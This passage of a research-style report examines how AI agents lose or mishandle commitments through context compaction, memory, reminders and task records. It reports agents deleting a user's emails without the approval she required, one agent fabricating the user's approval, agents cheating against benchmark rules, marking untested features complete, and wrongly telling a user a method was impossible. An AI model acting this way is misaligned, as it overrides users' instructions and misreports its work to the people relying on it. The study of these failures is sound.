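By the time the user changes the number of chairs, the agent may have requested a quote for 40, booked a delivery van and planned the seating. Replacing the main commitment doesn't update any of these.

Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, studied the same problem for conclusions drawn from facts. A simulated supply-chain assistant stored 24 facts, six of them wrong, along with the conclusions it drew from those facts. When the researchers corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory, the assistant answered 90.7% of questions correctly. When they also removed the conclusion, it answered 99.6% correctly. The assistant had access to the corrected fact in both cases, so the outdated conclusion was still misleading it.

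In a test by Chae and colleagues, only about a quarter of the conclusions that depended on a corrected fact needed repair. For example, if either a lift or a ground-floor entrance makes a delivery possible and the building has both, the delivery is still possible without the lift. The researchers had a model record which facts supported each conclusion when it reached that conclusion. These records covered only about half of the dependencies in the longest chains of reasoning, but led to at least 95% of the conclusions that had become wrong. The test used yes-or-no rules, which are more clear-cut than most office work.

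For the chairs, the agent should ask for a new quotation and revise the seating plan, but it can keep the supplier and perhaps the van. ActionWorkflow's rule of cancelling every subsidiary loop suits a cancelled task, but it would discard useful work after a partial replacement. If a subtask is itself a promise to someone else, such as a delivery slot agreed with the building manager, the agent must also tell that person about the change.

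### Keeping the history without acting on it

Overwriting old entries stops the agent from seeing them, but it also destroys evidence of what the user asked for. A user who finds 30 chairs in the office and remembers asking for 40 needs to be able to find Tuesday's message. Murshed considers overwriting the wrong method when the history itself is the record, as in an audit.

Showing the agent every old version can also make its answers less accurate. Spencer compared two ways of presenting changed facts to Claude Haiku 4.5. One mentioned the previous value in a sentence within the current entry, and the other gave each version a separate entry with its own dates. On questions about past values, the model answered 79 of 81 correctly with the sentence and 72 of 81 with the separate entries. The 81 answers came from 27 questions asked three times each, and the study mostly compared whole memory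 systems, so the format may not explain all of the difference. Still, the separate entries had no advantage even on questions about the past, where they should have been most useful.

A system can store the full history but keep it out of the agent's normal working context. *DuplexLedger* links each replaced value to its successor and retrieves only the active one. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule to agents that rejoin a team after an absence. Replaced information may stay in an audit store, but the returning agent can't act on it. In one test, this kept at least 92.6% of the valid information and rejected at least 98.4% of the outdated. The method gave no consistent benefit in a test where the replacements were explicit, which suggests that ordinary storage is enough if it records replacements clearly.

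Hiding old entries makes it harder to notice when one was wrongly marked as replaced. If the system treats a new order for another office as a replacement, the agent no longer sees the original order and drops a task that is still open. A short note in the current entry, such as "30 chairs; replaces Monday's order for 40", would help the agent and the user spot the error. The note also shows the agent the old number again, but makes clear that it no longer applies.

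## Why do agents drop tasks that are still open?

Agents can lose an open task when its entry is wrongly marked as replaced, but they also drop tasks that nobody has marked as closed. Sometimes the agent can no longer see the commitment, as when a summary of Monday's conversation leaves out "order 30 chairs once the budget is approved." In other cases the commitment is still in the agent's context, but the agent doesn't act on it, for example because it never checks whether the budget has been approved. A better record solves the first problem but may not help with the second.

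### How compaction removes a commitment

The harness usually starts compaction when the context reaches a set number of tokens (the word fragments that a model processes). A summary then replaces the history, though some harnesses also keep the original request or the latest messages word for word. At the next compaction, the model condenses that summary along with everything since, so later summaries can't restore a commitment that an earlier one left out. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used several models to compact histories of about 100,000 tokens, and the summaries averaged between 350 and 860 tokens.

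The timing of compaction matters too. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) criticises both usual triggers. If the harness waits until the context is nearly full, the agent spends many steps working with outdated and mistaken text. If it compacts at regular intervals, it often interrupts a subgoal and erases information the agent still needs.

### The inbox that an agent started to empty

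In February 2026 Summer Yue, whom Business Insider described as Meta's AI alignment director, posted about an accident with OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Yue had told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting emails from her inbox. The deletions reportedly started after the inbox's size triggered compaction.

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on this incident. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave it a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest which to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion.

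In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted emails before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30. In 28 of those 30, the compaction summary had left out the instruction to wait. When the researchers repeated the instruction straight after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In one of these, the agent itself wrote something resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. Losing the instruction therefore explains most of the deletions, but not all.

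The researchers produced the 100 sessions by continuing each of 20 summaries with five different phrases, so the percentages are less certain than they would be from 100 separate runs. Five summaries kept the instruction and 15 lost it, even though the summarising prompt had a heading for the user's constraints and preferences.

In a broader test, the researchers inserted 15 instructions of this kind into long conversations and agent logs, and on average only 17% survived compaction. Position made a large difference. With one combination of model and prompt, 36% of the instructions placed at the start of the tool-use logs survived, compared with 57% in the middle and 80% at the end. Real instructions did little better, as no method kept more than 28.6% of the 126 that the researchers found in reports of software problems that coding agents had worked on.

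Storing the instructions separately worked much better. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and copied any lasting instruction to a list, which the harness attached to every later summary. The list kept 90.3% to 95.1% of the inserted instructions, depending on the type of conversation. Prompting the summarising model to preserve such instructions also helped, but the summaries still lost more than 60% of them in ordinary chats.

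All of this evidence concerns standing rules, and the fix would need changes before it could keep an agent from dropping tasks. Its prompt tells the small model to skip instructions that apply only to the current task, so the model would probably ignore "order 30 chairs once the budget is approved". The model takes entries only from the user's messages, so it would miss a promise the agent volunteered. It also never removes entries, so a rule stays on the list even if the user later withdraws it.

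### Progress on disk, rules in the conversation

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on jobs that take hours in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. The agents reproduced research papers, rebuilt programs from scratch and trained small language models. Compacting earlier or later made no measurable difference to the results for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 compacted at least 15 times per run at the lowest compaction threshold.

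These agents did well because their work was in files. An agent that has forgotten which parts of a program it has written can open the folder and look. But the agents rebuilding a program also had to follow three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet, and these existed only in the conversation. On average, the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth omitted about two, even though the prompt had asked for constraints that should persist. Models varied widely, from an average of 0.51 missing rules per summary for Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The missing rules don't explain why some agents cheated, since the cheating began before the first compaction.

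The same researchers also studied tasks, using 44 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. They checked whether 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction appeared in the next summary. The summaries omitted 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue, and that it can continue without a rule, though it may then do the work incorrectly.

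The low figure for what to build is reassuring for the job an agent is currently doing, but it may not extend to promises about the future. A promise to order chairs once the budget is approved leaves nothing on disk until then, and the agent doesn't need it for its next step. In both respects it is more like a rule than a half-written program, so it may be as easy to lose as a rule. Neither study measured how often agents lose such promises.

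### Open work that a summary presents as finished

An agent can also drop a task when the task's description is still in its context. *CompAct-Bench* tested an agent on 200 tasks that it had completed in all three trial runs. The harness kept the user's request word for word and compacted only the work done so far, to about a tenth of its length. After compaction, the agent completed 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best of twelve summarising models, Claude Opus 5. It was allowed only as many further steps as the original run had used, so it might have finished some of the other tasks with more steps.

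Where the agent's progress was stored mattered here too. When compaction came three-quarters of the way through a coding task instead of a quarter, the success rate rose from 64.0% to 86.1%. The same delay lowered the success rate for web research, where the findings were only in the conversation, from 52.9% to 34.6%. In 57% of the cases where an agent gave up early instead of running out of steps, the summary had presented an open question as settled.

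Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, traced one such case. A user had asked for a tool that would remove stray line breaks and spaces from copied text. The agent, running on Qwen3.8-27B, settled on a way to do this, but the harness compacted the session before the agent had written the code. The agent then told the user that the method was impossible and built a workaround. The researchers restarted the session many times from just before the compaction, changing only how the harness compacted it.

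| Method | Qwen3.8-27B kept to its plan | GPT-6.1 Terra kept to its plan |
|---|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 | Not tested |
| Summary written by the model | 13 of 35 | 0 of 20 |
| The user's and agent's messages kept word for word, with most other text removed | 24 of 35 | 14 of 20 |

The researchers tested GPT-6.1 Terra with a version of the word-for-word record that could not retrieve the agent's earlier reasoning. This version kept the plan in 40 of 70 runs with Qwen.

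All 20 of GPT-6.1 Terra's summaries described the earlier work as a completed investigation that had found no solution. Qwen sometimes adopted a summary's wrong conclusion as its own, writing in one run that it had "confirmed earlier" that the method was unavailable. An agent that reads "looked into chairs; supplier can't deliver" in its own summary has no obvious reason to check again.

This is a single case, and Woolford and Suzuki designed the word-for-word method themselves. It also concerns a private plan that the agent was free to change, not a promise. But the request behind the plan was still open, and the agent wrongly told the user that part of it couldn't be done.

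### Prospective memory

Psychologists use the term prospective memory for remembering to do something at the right moment, such as taking a pill at nine or passing on a message when a colleague walks in. Retrospective memory is the recall of past information. A person can have a good retrospective memory and still forget to post the letter in their pocket.

Language models show a similar gap. In *TriggerBench* (2026), models given about 100,000 tokens could still recall nearly everything when asked, but were much less likely to act on an earlier instruction unprompted. So an agent that correctly answers "what did I ask you about the chairs?" may still fail to order them.

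*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests this over a simulated week. It adapts Virtual Week, a board game psychologists created to study how ageing affects prospective memory. The week has 80 steps and 81 scored tasks. At each step, the agent reads a short scene, picks one of three everyday activities and decides whether to carry out any tasks from a menu. The menu mixes tasks that are due with tasks for later and decoys. At breakfast, for instance, it might offer "Take antibiotic at breakfast", "Finish the intake form" and "Grab the grocery bag", when only the antibiotic is due.

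Some tasks depend on the time and others on an event. The agent can't see the clock, its email or nine other sources of information unless it checks them. Seven tasks carry over to a later day, and messages during the week cancel, reschedule or otherwise change some of the rest.

The menu lists the available tasks, so the agent doesn't have to recall them unaided, and the test mostly measures timing. The test also starts the agent at every step, so it doesn't cover cases where an agent promises to do something later but has no scheduler to start it.

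### Scoring missed and mistaken actions together

Liu and Gabriel use a score that counts both missed tasks and mistaken actions against the agent:

Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of due tasks the agent selected, FP the number of selected actions that were not due, and FN the number of due tasks it left out. The test adds each count over the whole week before calculating the score. The table applies the formula to one step at which three tasks are due: sending a budget note, joining a call that has moved, and checking in with a manager.

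| The agent selects | TP | FP | FN | Set-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The note and the call | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4/5 = 80% |
| The note and one irrelevant action | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2/5 = 40% |
| All three tasks and three irrelevant actions | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6/9 = 67% |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0/3 = 0% |

The formula gives a missed task and a mistaken action the same weight. For a real agent, one error can do much more harm than the other. For example, a late order for chairs is usually easier to fix than an unwanted one.

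### Eight models and eight setups

The researchers ran eight models, from Qwen3-8B to GPT-5.4, in eight setups. One setup gave the agent no help, and another had it keep a to-do list. Three used reminders to check for new information, which the agent could switch on itself in one setup and which came automatically every 60 or 30 simulated minutes in the other two. In the last three, several helper agents made suggestions, and a coordinator decided what to do in one setup and a vote decided in two. The two voting setups scored lowest, at 37.2% and 35.3%. The table shows the other six, with scores averaged over the eight models and mistaken actions totaled.

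| Setup | Set-F1 | Mistaken actions | Tasks from an earlier day done | Changed tasks done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 60.0% | 199 | 44.6% | 37.5% |
| To-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Optional reminders | 65.1% | 178 | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| Reminders every 60 minutes | 56.6% | 422 | 32.1% | 44.4% |
| Reminders every 30 minutes | 57.8% | 489 | 35.7% | 47.2% |
| Helpers with a coordinator | 45.2% | 273 | 10.7% | 20.8% |

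The 65.1% is the average over all eight models with optional reminders, although the paper's abstract attributes it to a GPT-5.4 agent. GPT-5.4 scored 79.1% in that setup, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.9% without any help.

Optional reminders lead only because of one small model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0% without help to 71.9% with them. Excluding it, the to-do list averages 65.0% and optional reminders 64.1%. All the models were also tested on the same week, so small differences between setups mean little.

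In every setup, agents completed at most half of the tasks from an earlier day and at most half of the tasks that had changed. These tasks are the most like the chair order, which waits from Monday to Wednesday and changes in between. In one run, GPT-5.4 had an immediate task and one from an earlier day to do at the same step, and did only the immediate one. In another, a Qwen model checked the clock at 11:00 and gave a routine dose of medicine, but didn't do a task that the user had moved to 11:00.

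The agent completed slightly fewer tasks from an earlier day with the to-do list than with no help, a difference of four out of 56. The reason may be that the instructions limited the list to five entries and told the agent to keep the most urgent. On Monday, an agent following those instructions could easily remove a promise that isn't due until Thursday, and then drop the task because it is no longer on the list.

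The agents did worst when they had to check for a task's trigger themselves. With optional reminders, they completed 54.7% of the tasks that required checking the clock, but only 10.0% of those that depended on another hidden source, such as an email. GPT-5.4 missed one task because it never checked whether a library book had arrived.

### Why more reminders led to more mistaken actions

Reminders every 30 minutes raised the number of checks from 106 to 203 and the share of clock-dependent tasks that agents completed from 46.4% to 60.4%. But across all eight models, mistaken actions rose by 290, from 199 to 489, while the published scores imply that correct actions rose by only about 35.

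The reminders came at fixed times, unrelated to when anything was due, and suggested sources to check without identifying a task. Most therefore arrived when the agent had little or nothing to do but many plausible actions to choose from. An agent that assumes a reminder means something is due will pick one of those actions. Liu and Gabriel likewise conclude that reminders mainly increase checking and often lead to over-selection.

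The effect of half-hourly reminders varied widely by model. Qwen3-32B improved from 51.4% to 57.5%, while Qwen3-14B fell from 43.1% to 30.3%. On average, the share of selected actions that were correct fell only from 66.7% to 63.2%, which suggests that a few models made most of the extra mistakes.

More information didn't solve the problem either. The helper agents made 1,661 checks, but the coordinator still scored worse than a single agent with no help. The difficulty was deciding what the information meant for each task. Software that blocks actions has to make the same decision, and the gates described earlier lowered one agent's score on this test by refusing tasks that were due.

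### Keeping an intention apart from the decision to act

Bei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents*, divide the work into four phases, which they took from psychological research on how people carry out delayed intentions:

1. Formation: a model reads each new message and stores any future goal that the user has expressed. The entry contains the goal, its condition, whether it is to be done once or repeatedly, and links to the messages that support it.
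2. Maintenance: the goal stays on the list until it is done or withdrawn, even if nobody mentions it again. If the user reschedules it, the system links the new message to the entry and leaves the original wording alone.
3. Initiation: when something new happens, the model rereads the messages behind each goal that might be affected. It then decides whether to act, wait, look up a missing fact, or mark the goal as satisfied or withdrawn.
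4. Enactment: the system combines the resulting actions with those the agent has proposed by itself, removes any that the evidence doesn't support, and records what the agent actually did.

Initiation addresses the weakness of the timed reminders. A message about chairs may point to the right promise without showing that it is due, so the model has to find evidence that the condition has been met as well as evidence for the goal.

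The researchers ran PM-Bench with five models and compared their system with seven alternatives. The strongest alternative was a separate memory agent that watches the work and sends a reminder when it finds something relevant.

| Set-F1 | No memory system | Selective reminders | Four-phase system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.2% | 72.7% | 76.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.6% | 64.8% | 73.2% |
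| GPT-4o | 47.8% | 69.1% | 70.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 51.8% | 68.5% | 76.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 42.2% | 72.2% | 70.7% |
| Average | 47.9% | 69.5% | 73.2% |

Both systems also reduced mistaken actions. Over the week, Sonnet 4.5 made 18 false alarms with no memory system, 7 with selective reminders and 8 with the four phases. Reminders therefore don't have to make an agent overactive. The helpful ones were about something specific in the agent's memory, whereas the half-hourly ones came whether or not there was anything to remember.

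The four-phase system's advantage over selective reminders is smaller than it appears in the table. With the two Claude models, it received feedback from the test's scorer after each simulated day, but the alternatives did not. In repeated runs with three models and no feedback, it beat the best alternative by an average of 1.94 percentage points on PM-Bench.

Bei and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. Discarding the stored goals whenever something new happened lowered the score by only about two points. Replacing the linked messages with the most recent ones lowered Haiku 4.5's score by 8.45 points and more than doubled its false alarm rate. On this test, rereading the original request before acting seems to have mattered more than keeping the list, perhaps because the menu already showed the agent which tasks existed.

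In one example, the user asked for a call to an insurance desk at a set time and later cancelled it. Two memory systems that search for related text proposed the call too early because the subject had come up in earlier events. One of them proposed it again after the cancellation. The four-phase system waited, removed the goal when the user cancelled, and did nothing at the original time.

The newest OpenAI or Anthropic model in these two PM-Bench studies is GPT-5.4, which is several versions older than GPT-6.1 Terra, the model that lost its plan in the compaction experiment. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often a current model would miss a task.

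The four-phase system can also drop a task that is still open, because it removes a one-time goal from the list as soon as the agent issues the action, without waiting for evidence that the action worked. Removing the goal early prevents repeats, and false alarms increased when the researchers switched this off. The problem doesn't show up in PM-Bench because selecting a due task in its simulated week always completes it. A real order can fail after the agent places it, and by then the goal is no longer on the list.

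## What should a record of commitments contain?

A commitment record needs enough detail for a session with no memory of the conversation to decide what to do next. If an agent records only "order 30 chairs", a later session can't find out who asked for them, whether the purchase depends on the budget, or whether an earlier session already tried to buy them. An agent that deletes the record as soon as it places the order has nothing to check if the order fails.

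Ding and colleagues call a record of commitments a task ledger. It covers tasks in progress, deadlines, dependencies and half-finished operations. They describe two typical failures: the agent treats a finished or cancelled task as open, or it resumes a task after the conditions for it have changed. In the works they surveyed, most researchers treated the ledger as ordinary memory, scoring whether the agent remembered a task but rarely whether it kept the entry up to date.

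### The fields and the evidence for them

Some fields have support from experiments in which researchers supplied or removed something similar and measured the effect. The case for the others rests on argument or observed mistakes.

| Field | Error it prevents | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Merging two orders with the same wording | Argument |
| Debtor | Two agents do a delegated task, or neither does | Argument |
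| Creditor and delegates | Dropping a task because someone without standing said so | Experiment, but naming the creditor without a current status made some agents ignore real cancellations |
| Wording and source message | Losing a condition in a paraphrase | Experiment: one model's false alarms more than doubled without the linked messages |
| Purpose | Carrying out a task that no longer helps anyone | Argument, from a robot's mistakes |
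| Trigger | Acting too early, or waiting for something that has already happened | Argument |
| Deadline | Leaving a late task unnoticed | Argument |
| Condition of satisfaction | Reporting success after an intermediate step | Argument, from recorded coding sessions |
| Status | Repeating finished work, or acting after a cancellation | Experiment: an accurate status reduced both errors, though not in every model |
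| Who changed the status, and why | Accepting a cancellation that nobody can trace | Argument |
| Request key | Placing the same order twice after a failure | Experiment |
| Receipt | Recording failed work as done | Experiment: recomputing status from receipts corrected most decisions that false entries had spoiled |
| Link to the replaced entry | Acting on an old version | Experiment, on stored facts |
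| Links to dependent entries | Leaving old subtasks in place after a change | Experiment, on conclusions drawn from facts |

Most of these experiments used records that researchers had written or checked, so they show how much an accurate field helps, but not whether an agent can fill it in correctly. When agents kept their own records in the group-chat trial, they often recorded cancellations from people who had no right to cancel.

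The entry below shows the chair order on Wednesday, after the supplier has confirmed it. The user is called Alice.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | C-102 |
| Debtor | Office agent |
| Creditor | Alice; no delegates |
| Wording and source | "Make it 30" (Alice, Tuesday 10:12), changing "Please order 40 chairs once the budget is approved" (Alice, Monday 9:05) |
| Purpose | Seats for the meeting rooms (stated by Alice) |
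| Trigger | Budget approval; occurred Wednesday 11:00 |
| Deadline | None given |
| Condition of satisfaction | The supplier has accepted an order for 30 chairs |
| Status | Fulfilled; reported to Alice, no answer yet |
| Last change | Wednesday 11:21, by the harness, because the supplier confirmed the order |
| Request key | 7f3a-91, saved Wednesday 11:19 |
| Receipt | Supplier's order 58213, for 30 chairs |
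| Replaces | C-101 (40 chairs), superseded by Alice on Tuesday |
| Dependent entries | C-103, delivery slot agreed with the building manager (open) |

The status field has two parts because the order exists but Alice hasn't accepted it. Entry C-101 stays stored outside the agent's normal context in case someone asks what happened to the other ten chairs.

The receipt also helps if the entry is wrong. Ding and colleagues argue that every action in the outside world should be traceable to the records that justified it. If "make it 30" had been meant for a different order, Alice could follow C-102 to order 58213 and ask the supplier to change it. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offered any way to roll back an agent's stored state or actions. Many actions cannot be literally undone, so the agent may have to compensate, for instance by returning the chairs.

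### Tasks that lost their purpose or faded with time

The case for recording a purpose comes mainly from robotics. Khalastchi (2026), in *When "No Worries" Went Wrong*, describes an office robot that Cogniteam built for a research consortium. The host of a meeting asked the robot to tell him when the consortium's manager arrived. The manager came in and the two men started talking. About ninety seconds later, the robot drove up and told the host that the manager had arrived, while the manager stood beside him.

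The announcement was true, and the robot had done what the host asked. But its software had no record of why the host wanted to know, and it didn't check whether the message was still useful. Checking that the commitment was open and that its trigger had occurred was not enough to prevent the mistake.

A recorded purpose lets the agent notice that a task may have become pointless, but the agent shouldn't cancel the task on that basis alone, because the person who assigned it may have had another reason for it. Khalastchi holds that a purpose the system has only inferred can't silently override an explicit instruction. If Alice's entry says the chairs are for the meeting rooms and the company then gives those rooms up, the agent should ask Alice before buying anything. The entry should also show whether she stated the purpose or the agent guessed it.

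The same robot could hold a task until it had the information it needed, such as Bob's location for a request to bring him a bottle. But the software sometimes removed waiting tasks only because time had passed. That clears out old entries but also drops tasks that somebody still wants. Khalastchi recommends storing the status of each task outside the robot's changing plans and naming the events that complete, cancel or expire it. For the chairs, if a month passes without budget approval, the agent should ask Alice about the task instead of deleting it.

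The longer a task is delayed, the more likely it is to have lost its purpose. Khalastchi examines another team's robot, which has to detour around a closed door on its way to remind someone to take their medicine. The person may have taken it by the time the robot arrives. In the published plan, the robot doesn't check this before speaking, although the public code includes an action for asking questions. Asking is safer than cancelling the reminder, since the person may not have taken the medicine. The evidence in this section comes from incidents and a review of one design, so it shows how the failure happens but not how often.

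### What an agent should do at the start of a session

The following procedure combines remedies that researchers have tested separately or only proposed.

1. Load every open entry, including those waiting for a trigger and those with an attempt whose outcome is unknown. Select them by status, because a search for text like the latest message can miss relevant entries.
2. Compare the entries with outside systems. Look for orders, payments, cancellations and changes that the last session may not have recorded.
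3. Check triggers and deadlines. If a task is due, also check that its purpose still holds and that the agent still has permission to act.
4. Act once. Save the attempt and its request key, then send the request.
5. Store the receipt, update the status and tell the creditor.

The agent also needs to search closed entries when a new request arrives. On Thursday it would load the delivery slot (C-103), which is still open, but not the fulfilled order (C-102). If Alice then mentioned the chairs again, the agent could mistake this for a new order.

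The permission check in step 3 reflects a warning from Ding and colleagues that an action someone authorised last week may no longer be allowed today. An agent with a stored trigger and a working payment card can make a purchase even after the company withdraws its consent.

Step 2 is difficult because evidence about one task is often spread across several places. *MEMTRACK* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 47 simulated workplace histories, with events in the chat program Slack, the ticketing system Linear and the code store Git. The histories averaged about 40 events and covered 878 hours (roughly five weeks). The researchers included conflicting information and irrelevant messages, then asked each agent a series of questions.

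In one history, a colleague writes in chat that a ticket documents the working version of some software. An agent that reads only the chat learns that the tests passed but not which version passed them. Another ticket in the same history has the status "done", although, according to its description, a complete understanding requires line-by-line analysis. "Done" might cover that analysis or only the first investigation, so the agent can't safely copy the status into its own record.

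In one test, GPT-5 answered about 60% of the questions correctly and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 14%. Adding a memory system, either Mem0 or Zep, made no significant difference. At least a fifth of the agents' tool calls repeated something they had already looked up. These results suggest that a record should include the location of each piece of evidence. If it contains "order 58213", for example, a later session can go straight to the right page of the supplier's website. The test doesn't show how often a current agent would misjudge a task's status, because both models are from 2025 and they only had to answer questions, not act.

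### A crash between placing an order and recording it

Suppose on Wednesday the agent sends the order for 30 chairs and the supplier accepts it, but the agent's computer crashes before saving the confirmation. The record still lists the task as open and due. In its next session, the agent orders 30 more, and the office ends up with 60.

Writing "ordered" before sending the request would prevent the second order. But if the agent crashed between the two steps, the record would show an order that didn't exist, and the office would get no chairs. Either sequence can lead to an error, because the agent can't update its own record and the supplier's at the same instant.

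The agent can avoid both errors by recording each attempt before making it. The entry contains the order's idempotency key and marks the attempt "outcome unknown", while the commitment itself remains open. A new session can then recover from a crash at any point.

| When the crash happens | What the record shows | What the supplier has | What the next session does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent saves the attempt | Open and due | No order | Saves an attempt with a new key, then orders |
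| After saving, before sending | Outcome unknown, key 7f3a-91 | No order | Sends the order with the same key, which creates it |
| After sending, before saving the confirmation | Outcome unknown, key 7f3a-91 | An order for 30 | Sends the order with the same key and gets the existing order back |
| After saving the confirmation | Fulfilled, order 58213 | An order for 30 | Nothing |

The two middle rows have the same record, but the supplier's position differs. The next session can't tell which case it is in, so it needs a response that works in both. Without the "outcome unknown" note, it would treat the task as not started and create a new key, and the supplier would accept a second order.

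Checking the supplier's website before resending a request helps, but Li proves that it isn't always enough when the service doesn't accept keys. Suppose an agent always completes the task within time T when its first request has been lost, so it sends a second request by then. Let λ be the delay before a completed order becomes visible. If the first request was only slow and takes effect after a delay δ > T + λ, the agent sees no order when it checks, sends the second request and creates a duplicate. Waiting and then checking would be safe only if δ had a known limit.

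Li also used simulated services to measure how waiting affects success rates and run times. When every slow request took 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking got the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour succeeded in 84% of runs, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. With keys on every service and software that attached them automatically, the success rate was 94% and the average run took 1.5 minutes.

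The key works only if the agent reuses it when repeating the request. None of the 432 cases in which an agent repeated a slow request with its original key produced a duplicate, compared with 68% of the 56 cases in which the first attempt had no key. Li tested replies that went missing within a session, not crashes between sessions, but an agent needs a stored key even more when it starts a new session. Ding and colleagues describe a related failure, in which an agent restored from a saved state writes a slightly different request and the service treats it as new.

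One reason to save a key instead of recalculating it is that the recalculated key may not match the original. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes the key from the agent's name, the type of action, its content and a block of time. A retry a few seconds later in the same block gets the same key, but a session that resumes the next day or rewords the delivery note would probably get a different one. Creating a random key once for each intended order and storing it with the order avoids both problems.

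Keys may also expire. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which a tool recognises a repeated key for 24 hours by default. If the agent crashes on Wednesday and resumes on Friday, the old key may no longer prevent a second order, so the agent should search the supplier's orders before sending anything. It also shouldn't reuse the key for a different quantity, because billing services of the kind Li simulated reject a repeated key if the details have changed.

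When a service accepts no keys and offers no way to check whether an action went through, the agent should record the outcome as unknown and ask a person. In Li's tests, the leading models duplicated 13% of actions on such services after a failure, compared with 28% to 31% on services where they could check but had no key. The rate was probably lower because the models asked a simulated operator for help in 87% of the cases where they couldn't check for themselves. The operator always knew whether the action had gone through, but a real colleague might not.

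### The statuses that deployed systems use

When an agent hands work to other software, the statuses it gets back seldom match the ones a commitment needs. Agent2Agent is a protocol that lets one agent delegate work to another. Google released it in 2025, and version 1.0 became final in March 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and its Tasks extension covers long-running tool calls. Temporal, a durable workflow engine, saves a program's progress so it can continue after a crash. Anthropic's harness for long coding projects keeps a list of features to build.

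| System | Open statuses | Closed statuses | Acceptance by the requester | Release | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent2Agent | Submitted, working, input required, authentication required | Completed, failed, canceled, rejected | No | Partly | A reference to an earlier task |
| Model Context Protocol | Working, input required | Completed, failed, cancelled | No | Partly | No |
| Temporal | Running | Completed, failed, cancelled, terminated, timed out, continued as new | No | Partly | No |
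| Anthropic's feature list | "passes: false" | "passes: true" | No | No | No |

Agent2Agent also has an "unspecified" state for tasks whose status is unknown. This state applies to the whole task, so an agent would still need to record separately that an order may or may not have gone through.

None of the four has a status for the requester's acceptance. In Winograd's network, a user who rejects a report sends the conversation back to the promise stage. In Agent2Agent, "completed" is final, and Ghumare notes that sending another message to a closed task returns an error. If a buyer orders chairs and the supplier's agent delivers bar stools and marks the task completed, the buyer has to open a new task to get the chairs.

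The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a draft of the extension, applies the status "completed" even to calls in which the tool itself returned an error. An agent that copied this status into its record could mark the chairs as ordered after the supplier had refused the payment, so it has to read the result as well.

Cancellation comes closest to release, but the statuses don't show whether the person who cancelled had the right to do so. Temporal's "cancelled" means the program handled a request to stop. Mistral AI's documentation for a similar engine separates "canceled", a graceful stop, from "terminated", a forced one. These statuses describe how the program ended, not whether anyone released the promise. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the Agent2Agent protocol, "rejected" means the agent has decided not to do the task, either at the start or later. It therefore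 covers both declining a request and breaking a promise, which Winograd kept apart.

In the Model Context Protocol, cancelling is only a request. The server has to acknowledge it but may finish the work anyway, so a task can end as "completed" after the client has cancelled it. The draft also lets the client delete its own data about the task as soon as it sends the cancellation. Deleting the data would be a mistake for a purchase, because the agent might never learn that the order had gone through.

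Existing systems are weakest at recording that one commitment has replaced another. An Agent2Agent message can list earlier tasks for context, but listing them doesn't close them. Temporal's "continued as new" status doesn't mark a replaced commitment either. Mistral AI explains that under the same status, the engine clears the history and a new run takes over. If a workflow is waiting for the chair budget, the promise to Alice is the same before and after the new run starts.

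Anthropic's feature list is the simplest of the four. According to a summary of the post *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, the first session writes a list of features, often more than 200, each initially marked "passes: false". Other notes on the post, *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, add that later sessions may edit only the "passes" field. Each session reads the progress notes and the code's history, and tests its feature in a browser before updating the list. Limiting edits to the "passes" field stops an agent from rewriting the requirements to fit its work. But a feature the user no longer wants would still be marked "false", and the next session could build it.

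The summary also reports that agents often marked features as complete without testing them from start to finish. Anthropic describes a later version of the harness in which one agent plans, another builds and a third evaluates. An observer quoted by InfoQ (2026) credited this separation with more reliable output. The evaluator gives a second opinion on whether the work is finished, but only the user can accept the work.

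These statuses suit the tool calls, delegated tasks and running programs they describe. An agent can store them as evidence while keeping its own status for the promise to its user. It should also save the other system's task ID, as the Model Context Protocol recommends, so that it can check on the job after a restart. The server may delete the job after a set time, so the agent should copy the result too.

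### What the record costs

The most serious drawback is that agents act on wrong entries, and a more detailed record has more details that can be wrong. In the experiments with gates, a false "done" mark usually made the agent skip the task without warning. Storing the source message and receipt with each entry helps, because the agent can then check them before an expensive or irreversible action.

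If someone says the door was locked ten minutes ago, the record should keep this as a report with a source and a time, not as the fact that the door is locked. The same applies to "The supplier says delivery is on Friday." Khalastchi recommends matching the amount of checking to how the agent will use the information. The agent can repeat the delivery date with a caution when answering a casual question, but it should check the date before booking people to unpack the delivery.

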